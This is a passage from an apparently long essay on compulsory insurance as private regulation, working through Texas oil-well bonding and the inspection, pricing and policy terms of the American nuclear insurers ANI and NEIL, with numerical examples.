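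In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) studied what happened next. Each producer had to post its bond when it renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so firms could not choose a later date. Boomhower could therefore compare firms that already had a bond with similar firms that did not yet need one.

The *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* gives the share of firms that left the industry each year.

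| Size of firm | Left in the year before | Left in the year bonds became compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |

*Firms that were already producing before 1997. Years run from March to February.*

Many of these firms were tiny. A fifth of Texas producers had revenues below about $27,000 a year. After allowing for oil prices and normal turnover, Boomhower estimates that the requirement raised the share of firms leaving in 2002 by about five to seven percentage points. Fewer firms left in each of the following years than before the law, so some that left in 2002 might have left soon anyway.

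Most of the wells kept producing under new owners. Among the smallest 60% of firms, 15.6% of leases changed hands that year, compared with 9% in the years before and after. The smaller producers that remained cut output by about 5%. Boomhower found that most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Some high-cost production that may have done more harm than it was worth stopped altogether.

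Firms leaving the industry abandoned about 16 wells a month before the requirement and about three a month afterwards. Violations of water protection rules fell by about a quarter across the industry, and small drillers accounted for most of the improvement. The American Economic Association attributes this partly to better practices and partly to the departure of the firms with the worst records.

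Blowouts, in which oil or gas bursts uncontrolled from a well, fell by 69% relative to the number of drilling rigs. This figure is less certain, because the records could not reliably link blowouts to particular firms. When Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison, the estimated fall was 51%, with a plausible range of about 5% to 97% based on the standard error. The evidence on abandoned wells is stronger, because the Louisiana comparison gave almost the same result as the Texas data alone.

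Even with the requirement, Texas still had more than 10,000 orphan wells in 2025, according to Mother Jones (2025), and more than 147,000 inactive wells with a known owner. Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's Orphaned Well Count Continues to Grow* describes how strong companies drill wells and, as output declines, sell them to a series of weaker ones. The last buyer may have neither the money nor the intention to plug them. A bond can prevent this only if it is large enough to deter the last buyer.

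### How much cover, and from whom

A legislature that makes insurance compulsory, whether for oil wells or, as some propose, for AI developers, has to decide how much cover to require. Tank owners, for example, needed $1 million of cover, about eight times the average cleanup cost of $125,000. The insurer therefore paid nearly the whole cost of an ordinary leak and had good reason to care about the tank's condition.

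Bonds for oil wells are often far smaller than the costs they are supposed to cover. Shih, Muehlenbachs and colleagues found in *Managing Environmental Liability* that the required bonds were less than the average cost of plugging an orphan well in 11 of the 13 states they examined. Oil & Gas Watch reports that Texas set its bond amounts in the early 1990s and that plugging a well now costs $20,000 to $40,000. In 2015, bonds covered only about a sixth of Texas's well cleanup costs, according to the Pulitzer Center (2021).

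On federal land, the average bond in 2019 was 2,122 dollars per well, while the estimated cost of cleaning up a well was 71,000 dollars, according to *Modernized Oil and Gas Bonding Protects American Taxpayers* by Taxpayers for Common Sense, which campaigns for larger bonds. A surety that stands to lose 3% of the cleanup cost has little reason to investigate a producer, and a producer that forfeits the bond instead of cleaning up saves almost 69,000 dollars per well.

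The federal government later raised the minimum to 150,000 dollars for a single lease and 500,000 dollars for all of a producer's leases in a state (Taxpayers for Common Sense, 2026). A proposed rule would return these minimums to 10,000 and 25,000 dollars, their levels in the 1950s and 1960s. Even the 500,000-dollar minimum may not cover all of a producer's wells in a state, since it would pay to clean up only seven at 71,000 dollars each.

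Larger requirements will also drive out some firms that could have operated safely and profitably, along with the dangerous ones. A surety has to investigate each producer, charges for doing so, and may ask a small firm for more than the risk justifies. If no surety will back a producer, the producer may have to deposit the full amount in cash.

The second choice is who may supply the cover. When a state fund offers cover for much less than the expected loss, almost every owner takes it and private insurers cannot compete. The fuel-tank funds kept stations in business and paid for cleanups, but they removed most of the owners' incentive to prevent leaks. By 2007, eight of the funds were insolvent, with unpaid liabilities of 2 billion dollars. A government that makes insurance compulsory before private insurers are ready to sell it may come under pressure to create such a fund.

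Public insurers can also base prices on risk. British Columbia's public workers' compensation board adjusts employers' premiums for their past claims (experience rating), and a 1991 federal law required the American deposit insurance fund to charge each bank according to its risk. Michigan moved from public to private insurance and from flat to risk-based prices at the same time, so the effects of the two changes cannot be separated. The effect of premiums on owners' incentives suggests that the change in pricing mattered more. Washington State combines public and private insurance by selling cheap reinsurance (insurance for insurers) to private tank insurers, who must pass the savings on to tank owners.

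The rules may also let large companies insure themselves. Large fuel sellers could do so if they passed strict financial tests.

### Minimum assets instead of insurance

Instead of requiring insurance, the government could require firms to have a minimum level of assets before they run a hazardous plant. Shavell's 2005 article compares the two policies. Which one works better depends largely on whether insurers can observe how careful a firm is.

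In the earlier chemical plant example, a shut-off system costing $0.5 million a year would cut the yearly probability of a $100 million accident from 2% to 1%. If owners had to hold at least $60 million in assets, the system would save them at least $0.6 million a year in expected losses, so they would buy it.

This rule would also shut out the owner with only 20 million, however useful the plant was. Suppose the plant earns 3 million a year before accident costs. With the system in place, the plant costs society 1.5 million a year, so it should stay open. Compulsory full insurance from an insurer that inspects would keep it open and lead the owner to install the system.

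If the insurer cannot tell whether a plant has the system, it has to charge the same premium either way, and even rich owners lose their reason to install it. The minimum asset rule does more for safety in this case, although an accident at a plant whose owner has 60 million would leave 40 million of harm uncompensated.

The Texas requirement worked partly like a minimum asset rule. When a producer that no surety would back posted a cash deposit, it proved that it had that much money. This may be why so many of the smallest firms left.

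### Suing an insurer for a bad inspection

Insurers that inspect their customers' sites risk being sued for doing it carelessly. American law generally imposes no duty to rescue a stranger, but someone who volunteers to help must take reasonable care. Logue explains that courts in most states have extended this rule to safety inspections. If an insurer's engineer carelessly misses a crack in a boiler and it explodes, the people injured may be able to sue the insurer directly for more than the policy would have paid. If the insurer had not inspected the boiler, it would owe them nothing beyond the policy.

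Officials at some large insurers told Logue that the risk of being sued made them reluctant to become too involved in their customers' safety decisions. Insurers have an interest in saying so, and only their private records could show how many inspections this fear has prevented. But the legal risk is real, and it gives insurers a reason to offer less advice than they could.

Logue discusses several ways to change the law. Some states have passed "Good Samaritan" statutes that protect insurers, or particular kinds of insurer, from such suits. Courts or legislatures could instead extend insurers' liability to include failing to recommend precautions that a reasonable insurer would have recommended.

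To see how the rules differ, suppose the chemical plant's insurer has sold a policy that pays only 20 million of the 100 million in harm from an accident. Without an inspection, the yearly chance of an accident is 2%. A careful inspection costs 0.3 million a year and lowers the chance to 1%, while a careless one costs 0.05 million and lowers it to 1.7%. If a court finds the insurer negligent after an accident, the insurer pays for all the harm.

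| Insurer's choice | Protected from suits | Liable for careless inspection | Liable also for failing to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 0.40 | 0.40 | 2.00 |
| Careless inspection | 0.39 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Careful inspection | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

*The insurer's expected yearly cost in millions of dollars.*

The insurer chooses the careless inspection under a Good Samaritan law. Under the rule in most states, it avoids the risk of a lawsuit by not inspecting at all, which is slightly worse for people living near the plant than a careless inspection. It inspects carefully only if the law also makes it liable for doing nothing. That rule raises its costs, and therefore its premiums, by about 0.1 million a year. Where insurance is voluntary, some firms might then go without it, and some insurers might stop selling it.

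If the policy covers the full 100 million, these legal differences matter much less. The insurer then expects to pay 2 million a year without an inspection, 1.75 million with a careless one and 1.3 million with a careful one, so it inspects carefully whatever the courts do. Logue therefore treats full cover as the case in which courts should enforce contract terms that disclaim liability for inspections. A legislature can give insurers a reason to inspect carefully by requiring enough cover, without changing the law on negligence.

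## Insurers' inspections of nuclear power plants

Owners of American nuclear power plants must carry two kinds of insurance, and each kind has only one seller. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of companies that jointly cover a risk too large for any one of them, pays for harm to the public. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by the utilities, pays for damage to their own plants. Both send engineers to inspect the reactors. A Victorian factory owner whose boiler failed an inspection could keep running it uninsured or try another insurer, but a nuclear operator has little chance of doing either.

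### Who pays after a reactor accident

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to make sure that victims of a nuclear accident would receive money and to stop the fear of enormous claims from keeping private companies out of nuclear power (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021, *The Price-Anderson Act*, draft report to Congress). The Act limits what the industry has to pay and arranges the money in layers. *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, gives the amounts as of July 2025.

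| Layer | Who pays | Amount available |
|---|---|---|
| First | ANI | $500 million for each site |
| Second | Every reactor in the scheme, up to about $158 million each | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same reactors, up to about $7.9 million each | About $0.75 billion |
| Anything more | Congress decides whether to provide relief | No set amount |

The second layer consists of retrospective premiums, which the owners pay only if an accident does more than $500 million of harm. Ninety-five reactors take part, including one at San Onofre in California that no longer runs. If an accident did $10 billion of harm, ANI would pay the first $500 million and the owners would pay the other $9.5 billion, at $100 million per reactor. The charge for the damaged reactor would be the same as for any other.

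Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S* (2016) argues that this pooling gives operators no financial reason to consider the hazards of their own plant or location. That is nearly true of the second layer, where an owner with one reactor pays about 1% of the bill for its own accident. It is less true of the first layer, because ANI charges some plants more than others. The risk of losing the reactor also gives the owner a financial reason to consider these hazards.

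ANI partly determines how much insurance the law requires. According to the NRC's *Increase in Maximum Amount of Primary Nuclear Liability Insurance*, a large reactor must carry the maximum that private insurers offer at reasonable cost and on reasonable terms. The maximum was $450 million in 2023, when ANI wrote to the NRC about an increase, and is now $500 million.

The first layer has had one serious test, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in March 1979. According to the NRC, insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had evacuated, and the insurers later reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, roughly half of the $140 million then available, so the owners of other reactors did not have to contribute.

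The accident also left a ruined reactor to clean up. The NRC worried that an operator might not be able to afford such a cleanup, and it now requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each site to pay for stabilising and decontaminating the reactor. Only NEIL sells this insurance. The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* says that operators must tell the NRC every April how much of this cover they have and who provides it.

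### What ANI's engineers examine

Insurance companies founded the pool American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) in 1956, under a different name, and had to set its first premiums with very little accident data. ANI now insures the whole nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium enrichment to the burial of waste. On WTW's podcast *The Atomic Effect* (2026), ANI engineer Seth Breitmaier said the two goals of its inspections are to make claims less likely and to ensure that ANI can defend itself against those that do arise.

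The inspectors check how a plant monitors its radioactive discharges and the groundwater beneath it. They also review fire protection, the storage and shipping of radioactive waste, and the plant's readiness for an emergency. A separate policy covers claims by contract workers who say radiation has made them ill. For that policy, the inspectors look at how the plant controls contamination, measures each worker's dose and trains its staff.

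Much of the insurers' inspection work has little to do with a meltdown. *Role of American Nuclear Insurers in reducing occupational radiation exposure*, a conference paper from ANI in 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident, explains that the pool was set up with a major accident in mind, but that workers' claims over routine exposure were becoming a more likely source of losses. Its engineers therefore began to examine radiation protection programmes and their management.

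The second goal, defending against claims, can make an insurer's interest differ from the public's. If a former contractor develops cancer, good dose records help ANI show that the plant did not cause it. The records save ANI money whether or not anyone receives less radiation. But the same monitoring can reveal a leaking pipe or a careless work crew, so a plant that improves its records will probably become somewhat safer as well.

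When inspectors find a weakness, they recommend a change. American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety* describes these recommendations as meant to reduce the probability and consequences of a loss. The licence holder is responsible for correcting the problem, even if it has hired another company to run or dismantle the plant. Breitmaier said that if a hazard remains, it can affect the site's premium or even whether ANI will insure the site.

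If ANI refused to insure a plant, the operator would lose the liability cover that the law requires, and no other pool could replace it. ANI is more likely to refuse a plant that has not opened yet. Its engineers, underwriters and claims staff review a new plant's site and design before insuring it, and Breitmaier warned developers that ANI "does not rubber-stamp new policies". A site with radioactive contamination from earlier operations can take months to review, because ANI will not pay for that contamination. ANI may issue a policy before the operator has finished writing all its safety programmes, and then check on them over several years as the plant is built.

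American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) has a limited stake in a very large accident because the pool never pays more than $500 million. Suppose a precaution lowers the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident by 1 in 10,000. It prevents an expected $1 million of harm a year but saves ANI only $50,000. Trout points out that ANI's maximum cover has not grown substantially since 1957 after inflation. Its first policies had a limit of $60 million, according to its published history. That is close to $700 million in today's money.

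### The Engineering Rating Factor

Experience rating would be useless for reactor accidents. Nearly every American reactor has gone its whole life without a large liability claim, so insurers cannot use claims records to tell well-run plants from the others. In 1981 ANI introduced the Engineering Rating Factor, which adjusts a plant's premium based on inspectors' findings. According to Trout, a poor result can add a surcharge to the base premium. Breitmaier confirms that ANI still uses such a factor. The premium also depends on how many people live nearby and whether valuable property, such as a data centre, is next door.

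The sums are small. In 2025 the average premium was about $1.1 million for a site with one reactor and $1.5 million across all sites. If the factor could lower the premium by 20% or raise it by 30%, the best-rated single-reactor site would pay about $880,000 a year and the worst-rated about $1.43 million, a difference of $550,000.

A reactor of 1,000 megawatts that sells its electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour earns $960,000 a day. Moving from the worst rating to the best would therefore save its owner about as much in a year as the reactor earns in 14 hours. American Action Forum's *Putting Nuclear Regulatory Costs in Context* (2017) estimates that regulation costs the average plant $60 million a year, including paperwork, government fees and required equipment. The think tank is arguing that regulation is too expensive, but even if the true figure were half as large, the saving on the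 premium would be less than 2% of it.

A 30% surcharge would add $330,000 a year to the premium. If the fault behind it cost $5 million to correct, the premium savings alone would justify the repair only if the owner expected the surcharge to last at least 15 years.

The owner may also get some of the surcharge back. ANI puts about 75% of each liability premium in a reserve fund that can pay only for losses and related expenses. After ten years, it refunds part of the money based on the whole industry's losses, so each plant has very little to gain from its own efforts, as with the refunds at the New England mill mutuals. If refunds are proportional to what each plant paid in, a year with few claims could return up to $247,500 of the $330,000 surcharge a decade later.

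Even a surcharge that doubled the average premium would add only $1.1 million a year, so the Engineering Rating Factor is too small a financial incentive to justify a major safety improvement. It might still encourage cheap improvements, such as better training or more frequent groundwater tests. A poor rating could also embarrass a plant's managers in front of their superiors. American builders similarly seem to dislike an experience modification above 1.00 for reasons beyond the extra premium. Nobody has measured whether poor ratings have this effect at nuclear plants.

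### The terms of a NEIL policy

NEIL was founded after the Three Mile Island accident. Utilities already had a property mutual, Nuclear Mutual Limited, which later merged into NEIL. Operators must report their insurance to the NRC, so some of NEIL's policies are public. *Nuclear Insurance Protection* (Hyde, 2007), a letter on behalf of the South Texas Project, lists the policies for that two-reactor plant. The plant had $2.75 billion of cover under three policies, more than twice the present legal minimum. It paid a premium of $1.96 million for the first $500 million.

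The first policy gives NEIL the right to inspect the plant at any reasonable time. If an inspector discovers a dangerous condition in a machine or pressure vessel, NEIL can ask the operator to take it out of service without delay. NEIL also has its own standards for staff qualifications and for operating and maintenance practices, and can ask the operator to correct any breach. If the operator does not comply, NEIL can immediately suspend cover for any damage that results. The suspension takes effect when NEIL delivers a written notice and lasts until NEIL formally restores the cover.

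This condition is much stronger than a surcharge on ANI's premium. Suppose an inspector finds a cracked turbine blade. Stopping to replace it now would cost the operator $30 million in lost output, while running until the next planned shutdown would carry a 10% chance of $400 million in damage. If the damage were insured, the operator would pay only the deductible, which was $2.5 million at South Texas. Its expected loss would be $250,000, so it would keep running. If NEIL suspends cover for the blade, the expected loss rises to $40 million and the operator has good reason to stop.

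Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) can withdraw cover for a cracked turbine blade while still insuring the rest of the plant against fire. This makes a threat to withdraw cover easier to carry out than it was for boiler insurers, who usually had to either cover a boiler or refuse it. NEIL can also suspend some or all of its cover if the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission suspends a reactor's licence or orders the reactor to shut down.

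Withdrawing cover puts pressure on an operator only if the operator could pay for the damage itself. A company without the assets to pay would have little more to lose by running the turbine uninsured. NEIL's members are in a stronger financial position. AM Best (2025), which rates insurers' finances, reports that NEIL requires each member to have an investment-grade credit rating or provide collateral.

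The policy also leaves some losses with the operator. It covers sudden accidents but excludes wear, metal fatigue, corrosion and other slow deterioration. Several stakeholders told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) that replacing a steam generator, which uses the reactor's heat to make steam for the turbine, can cost between $500 million and $1 billion. An operator whose steam generator corrodes has to pay that cost itself, so it has a reason to maintain the equipment even without inspections.

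Under its policy, NEIL agrees not to sue companies that supplied parts or services to the plant, even if their work caused the accident, which gives up one way of pressing suppliers to be careful. ANI's liability policy likewise covers contractors working at the site. These terms avoid years of litigation about who was to blame, but they leave the operator with most of the responsibility for choosing careful suppliers and checking their work.

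NEIL also protects itself against lawsuits over its inspections. Its policy states that inspections are solely for insurance purposes and that neither an inspection nor any advice is a promise that the plant is safe. Some American insurers are reluctant to inspect because they fear such lawsuits. Trout argues that a law that channels liability towards the operator, as Price-Anderson does, can also protect insurers and so encourage them to do more.

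### Why the members police each other

If NEIL's losses exceed what it can pay, it can demand a retrospective premium of up to ten times each member's annual premium. For South Texas, the maximum under the first policy was $19.6 million. The operator would have had 20 business days to pay, and would have owed its share even if NEIL had suspended the operator's cover. The obligation lasted for six years after the policy year ended. NEIL has never used this power, according to AM Best, and it aims to keep enough money to pay for two losses at the full policy limit.

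The members therefore have a financial interest in each other's plants. Suppose 50 members each pay a premium of $2 million, which lets NEIL call for another $20 million from each, or $1 billion in total. One badly run plant has a 1% chance each year of an accident that would require the full $1 billion. The plant could halve that chance by spending $3 million a year.

The improvement would save the members $5 million a year in expected payments. The badly run plant would save only $100,000 of this, so it would not spend the $3 million by choice. The other 49 members would save $4.9 million between them, so they would want the plant to make the improvement. Each would save only $100,000, which is too little to justify sending its own engineers, but together they can easily afford an insurer that inspects the plant and insists on the change.

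Members share smaller losses in ordinary years in the same way, because NEIL returns surplus money to its policyholders and can stop doing so after a bad year. Companies' interest in one another's safety also extends beyond NEIL. After the $10 billion accident in the earlier example, a company with ten reactors would owe $1 billion under the Price-Anderson Act, even if all ten had perfect records. An accident can also lead to new rules for the whole industry, as Three Mile Island led to the requirement for property insurance.

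A mutual also tends to know its customers well. Trout observes that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers acting like regulators involve mutuals. Their owners benefit directly when losses fall, and members who know the business are harder to deceive. In its policy, NEIL describes its relationship with its members as "cooperative rather than adversarial" and offers to settle disputes through a review by senior people from the industry.

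The operators who own NEIL also have to follow its standards, so they might agree to keep the standards low if meeting them was expensive. They would be more tempted to do this for precautions that mainly protect the public, because NEIL pays for damage to the plants, related business interruptions and the work of making a site safe afterwards, but not for harm to the public.

### NEIL and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

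After Three Mile Island, the industry also set up its own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the operating companies fund. Devanney, a blogger critical of the NRC, argues that the accident made the companies realise that Price-Anderson had already made them each other's insurers. INPO then sent teams of experienced plant operators to every site. Devanney believes these teams knew far better than the government's inspectors what to look for.

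INPO grades each plant and usually keeps the results private. It cannot fine anyone or take away a licence. Part of its influence comes from NEIL. Under the South Texas policy, the operator had to tell NEIL within seven days and pay an additional premium if INPO put the plant in Category Five, the lowest grade.

The policy ended automatically if INPO suspended or cancelled an operator's membership and the operator failed to tell NEIL within five business days. An operator that reported in time would keep its cover at first, but NEIL's board could cancel any policy with 60 days' notice. An operator whose policy ended would have no ordinary way to meet the NRC's insurance requirement. Devanney writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, and these terms make that plausible.

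This arrangement gives NEIL an expert opinion on how well a plant is run, which would be expensive to reproduce with its own engineers. It also lets INPO criticise an operator frankly in private and still expect it to act, since an operator that ignores the criticism may end up paying more for insurance or losing its cover.

### Whether competition would weaken standards

In the 1980s, people in the industry disagreed about whether competition between insurers selling property cover to nuclear plants would weaken safety standards. The insurance companies had set up a property pool alongside their liability pool in the 1950s, and later merged the two into what became American Nuclear Insurers (ANI). The utilities' mutual insurers also sold property insurance.

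Competition between insurers can weaken safety standards. If one insurer will cover a plant only if it spends $5 million on fire barriers, and another will cover it as it stands, an operator short of money will choose the second. The stricter insurer then has to relax its standards or lose customers. Trout adds that an insurer which pays for safety research or advice may not recover the money, because a competitor can offer a lower premium to the plants that became safer as a result.

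Competition can also favour strict insurers, such as the New England mill mutuals and the private insurers of Michigan's fuel tanks. A competitor that accepted every mill or tank at the same price would have attracted the worst risks and lost money on them.

Lax standards take longer to hurt an insurer of nuclear reactors than an insurer of fuel tanks. Fuel tanks leak often enough that an insurer that accepts bad ones will soon notice its mistake, but an insurer that accepts badly run reactors could collect premiums for decades before an accident exposed it, and its managers might have retired by then. Competition between insurers is therefore more dangerous for reactors than for fuel tanks, unless the insurers' owners would have to pay for the accident themselves, as the members of a mutual do.

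The dispute was never clearly tested, because the competition ended. NEIL now insures essentially all American nuclear plants against damage. American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance* explains that ANI reinsures part of that risk for NEIL. Both organisations therefore have an interest in preventing damage to the same reactors, and an operator cannot bargain with one by threatening to switch to the other.

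### Evidence that the inspections improve safety

The main statistical evidence is a finding by the researcher Gudgel, cited by Trout, that ANI's Engineering Rating Factor correlates with the NRC's reports on the same plants and with a safety index from INPO. There would be no such correlation if ANI set credits and surcharges at random or to please its customers, so the finding suggests that premiums partly reflect how well each plant is run.

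The agreement between the ratings does not show that ANI discovered anything. Breitmaier said that when ANI judges whether a new operator is ready, it follows the NRC's evaluation and reviews INPO's work when it can. ANI describes its own inspections as independent, but it keeps in touch with both organisations to avoid duplicating their work. If its engineers copied the others' conclusions, the ratings would agree even more closely.

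A researcher could test whether ANI adds information by taking plants that the NRC and INPO rate equally and checking whether those that ANI rates worse later have more leaks, fires or excessive radiation doses. ANI is most likely to add information on groundwater and workers' exposure, where it faces claims of its own. American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering* lists both among the specialities of ANI's staff.

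An insurer could also improve safety by giving operators a stronger reason to correct faults that others have found. To test this, a researcher would have to compare plants that received a surcharge with similar plants that did not, because some of the improvement after a surcharge would be regression to the mean. The NRC would probably also have been pressing the same plant to improve.

INPO, NEIL and the Engineering Rating Factor all appeared within a few years of Three Mile Island, while the NRC was changing its own rules. If reactors became safer in the 1980s, any of these changes could have been responsible. The United States also has no uninsured power reactors to compare with the insured ones.

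Gudgel's doctoral dissertation, *Insurance as a Private Sector Regulator and Promoter of Security and Safety* (2022), combines case studies of nuclear power, environmental pollution and the security of hospital computers. It concludes that insurance can improve the safety of firms that use new technologies. This conclusion leaves open how much insurers have contributed to the safety of American reactors.

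The contracts give the best reason to think that the insurers have some effect. ANI's premium can hardly change a decision about an expensive repair, but NEIL can refuse to cover damage from a fault that the operator would not correct, leaving the operator to pay hundreds of millions of dollars. NEIL's members would have to help pay for such damage if it were too lenient. The threat of losing coverage is most effective for faults that could wreck a turbine or a reactor. Where a fault endangers only the public, the operator's incentive to correct it depends much more on the NRC.

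## How insurers price accidents that have hardly ever happened

The pools that first insured American reactors in the 1950s had to price accidents that had never injured a member of the public. They lacked the long record of past losses that car and fire insurers rely on. Boiler insurers had faced a milder version of the same problem ninety years earlier.

### What insurers do with loss data

An insurer uses past losses to set the overall price of a type of cover, to tell safer firms from riskier ones, to learn which precautions work, and to decide how much capital to hold against a very bad year. Some of these tasks require far more data than others.

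Setting the overall price takes the least data, because the insurer can pool the records of many firms. If 100 chemical plants each have a 1% yearly chance of a $100 million accident, they will very probably have between 4 and 17 accidents over ten years. An insurer that knew only that record would estimate the yearly chance at somewhere between 0.4% and 1.7%. That range is wide, but the insurer can start with a price inside it and adjust as the record grows.

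Telling the plants apart is much harder. A plant with a 1% yearly chance of an accident has a 90% chance of going ten years without one (0.99 to the tenth power). A plant that is twice as dangerous has an 82% chance. If half the plants are of each sort, ten years without an accident raise the probability that a given plant is one of the safer ones from 50% to only 53%. The insurer would need about 290 accident-free years to be 95% sure.

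An accident is stronger evidence, but still not strong. A plant that has one during the decade has about a 66% chance of being the more dangerous sort, so an insurer that raised its premium because of the accident would be wrong about a third of the time. Records are nearly useless for reactor accidents, because plants with yearly chances of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 5,000 would go a decade without an accident 99.9% and 99.8% of the time.

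Insurers can also use claims to learn whether a precaution works, but only if they have many records. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a second shut-off system cuts the annual risk of an accident from 2% to 1%, an insurer would need about 2,400 plant-years of records with the system and as many without it. It could collect these by following roughly 240 plants of each kind for ten years, provided the plants were otherwise alike.

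The capital an insurer needs depends on its worst years, which it has seen least often. The 100 plants cost their insurer 100 million dollars in an average year, but there is about a 2% chance of four or more accidents in one year. If the plants share a hidden defect or stand in the same earthquake zone, the chance of several accidents together is higher, and the insurer may not be able to tell this from decades of ordinary years.

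Boiler insurers had enough claims to do the first of these jobs but never enough to do the last. According to Fitch, the founders of the Hartford company based their first rates partly on the limited experience of English insurers, but probably mostly on judgment. They charged 1% to 1.5% of the amount insured, depending on the steam pressure, so a plant with $4,000 of cover paid $40 to $60 a year. The average rate fell below 1% as experience accumulated.

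Even after fifty years of claims, insurers could not tell how bad a catastrophe might be. They had long considered 5,000 dollars suitable cover for a boiler. Then the Brockton explosion of 1905 did about 250,000 dollars of property damage, and three boilers that blew up in Milwaukee in 1909 did 125,000. Fitch thought that predicting such losses from earlier ones was like predicting an earthquake from the dates of past earthquakes. He warned that one disaster under the new, larger policies might push the loss ratio higher than insurers had ever seen.

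### The first prices for nuclear liability

In the mid-1950s a $5 million liability policy was large, and all the world's insurers together would probably have covered a single customer for no more than $20 million. Companies planning reactors wanted $50 million to $100 million. In response, American insurers formed the pools from which ANI later grew, with a combined limit of $60 million per site. Richard Butler's *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard*, written for actuaries in about 1959, describes how the pools set their prices.

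Insurers could get little help from the government. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then oversaw the nuclear industry, published estimates of the chance that a large reactor would have a serious accident in a given year. Some of its experts declined to give a number, and the others' estimates ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. A complete meltdown could cause between $500,000 and $7 billion in property damage and kill between zero and 3,400 people. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the probability came from a poll of experts, and the commission admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" its exact size.

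If a 60 million dollar policy has a 1 in 100,000 chance of paying out in full each year, the expected loss is 600 dollars a year, which would not cover an inspector's visit. If the chance is 1 in a billion, the expected loss is 6 cents a year.

The pools therefore looked at other things that were very valuable and very unlikely to be destroyed, such as the suspension bridges around New York and the great ocean liners. Butler says these comparisons were inconclusive. The pools also considered what banks charge for a stand-by loan, where the bank promises to lend money if the customer needs it. The usual fee was a quarter to half of one per cent a year, or $150,000 to $300,000 on $60 million. The pools reasoned that an insurer must earn something for tying up its capital, however remote the danger.

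To set prices for individual reactors, the pools invented an imaginary reactor, priced that, and rated every real one against it on five factors:

- the type of reactor, since the pools thought some designs more hazardous than others;
- its use, because a reactor that staff start and stop often is probably riskier than one that runs steadily;
- its power, which is a fair measure of the harm it could do;
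- its location, since an accident in a desert would hurt fewer people than one near a city;
- its containment, the outer shell meant to hold in any radioactive release.

These factors gave a price for the first million dollars of cover. Further millions cost less, because larger losses are less likely. The highest quote was for a big power reactor due to open in about 1961. Its first million cost 56,000 dollars a year. Each of the next four cost 50% of that, each of the next five 20%, each of the next ten 10%, each of the next twenty 5%, and each of the last twenty 2.5%. The total was 364,000 dollars a year for 60 million of cover. The lowest quote for the same amount was 30,500 dollars.

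Butler admitted that the pools' approach was largely "flying by the seat of your pants". The highest price quoted was about 600 times the expected loss on the experts' most pessimistic estimate. The insurers may have thought a serious accident far more likely than the experts did. But the price was also not far above the fee for a stand-by loan, so they may simply have been charging for the use of their money, and we can't tell which from the price alone.

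The pools used the five factors to charge some reactors twelve times as much as others, though they had no claims to base prices on. Most of the factors were fixed once the reactor was built, and none measured how well the owner trained its staff or maintained its pumps. Owners could get a lower premium by choosing a remote site, but running the plant carefully did little to reduce it. ANI began adjusting premiums for inspectors' findings only in 1981, through its Engineering Rating Factor.

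The ten-year refunds that ANI still pays began as a way for the pools to avoid paying tax on their reserves. Butler points out that the refunds also gave the pools an answer to customers who found the prices high, since a refund would later correct an excessive price. But the pools could not ask for more money if the price turned out to be too low.

### McClure's formula for nuclear property insurance

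In the thirteen years to the end of 1971, the separate pools that insured reactors against damage earned about 47 million dollars in premiums and incurred nearly 15 million in losses, the largest of them about 3.5 million. But the pools were now selling policies of 100 million dollars, so one accident could cost more than twice all the premiums they had collected, even though their record so far looked like a good reason to cut prices.

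A committee of five actuaries had to decide how far to trust such a record. McClure, in *An Actuarial Note on Experience Rating Nuclear Property Insurance* (1972), explains their solution. Workers' compensation insurers split each claim at a fixed amount and give the part above it less weight, and the committee did the same on a much larger scale. It called the first 5 million dollars of any loss normal and the rest excess. The rate for the coming year is the basic rate multiplied by

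M = (An + Z·Ae + (1 − Z)·Ee) / Et.

*An* is normal losses over the past ten years divided by the premiums for those years. *Ae* is the same ratio for excess losses over the past twenty years. *Et* is the share of premiums that the pools expected to pay out in losses of all sizes, which was 0.664. *Ee* is the half of that share, 0.332, that they set aside for excess losses.

*Z* is the credibility of the record of excess losses:

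Z = P / (P + 500 million),

where *P* is the premium earned over twenty years, in dollars. The record gets half the weight once the pools have earned 500 million dollars. The committee chose that figure because it wanted a great deal of premium behind so high a weight, and expected the pools to reach 500 million in about 1982. In practice, it rounded the results into a table of steps.

In McClure's worked example, normal losses are 15 million dollars on 45 million of premiums, so *An* is 0.333. There have been no excess losses, so *Ae* is zero. Twenty-year premiums are 48 million, so the credibility from the table is 0.10. The formula's numerator is 0.333 + 0 + 0.90 × 0.332, or about 0.632. Dividing by 0.664 gives a modification of 0.951, a discount of 4.9%. If the pools had given the absence of excess losses full credibility, the discount would have been about 50%.

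The actual discount for 1972 was 7.7%. McClure also calculated how losses would change the rate. A single loss of 50 million dollars would raise it to 6.0% above the basic rate. Losses of 12 million in total, with none above 5 million, would raise it by 12.7%. The formula reacts more strongly to several moderate fires than to a disaster four times as costly because it treats the disaster largely as bad luck. On yearly premiums of 15 million dollars, an extra 6% brings in 0.9 million, so the pools would have had to pay for the disaster out of capital.

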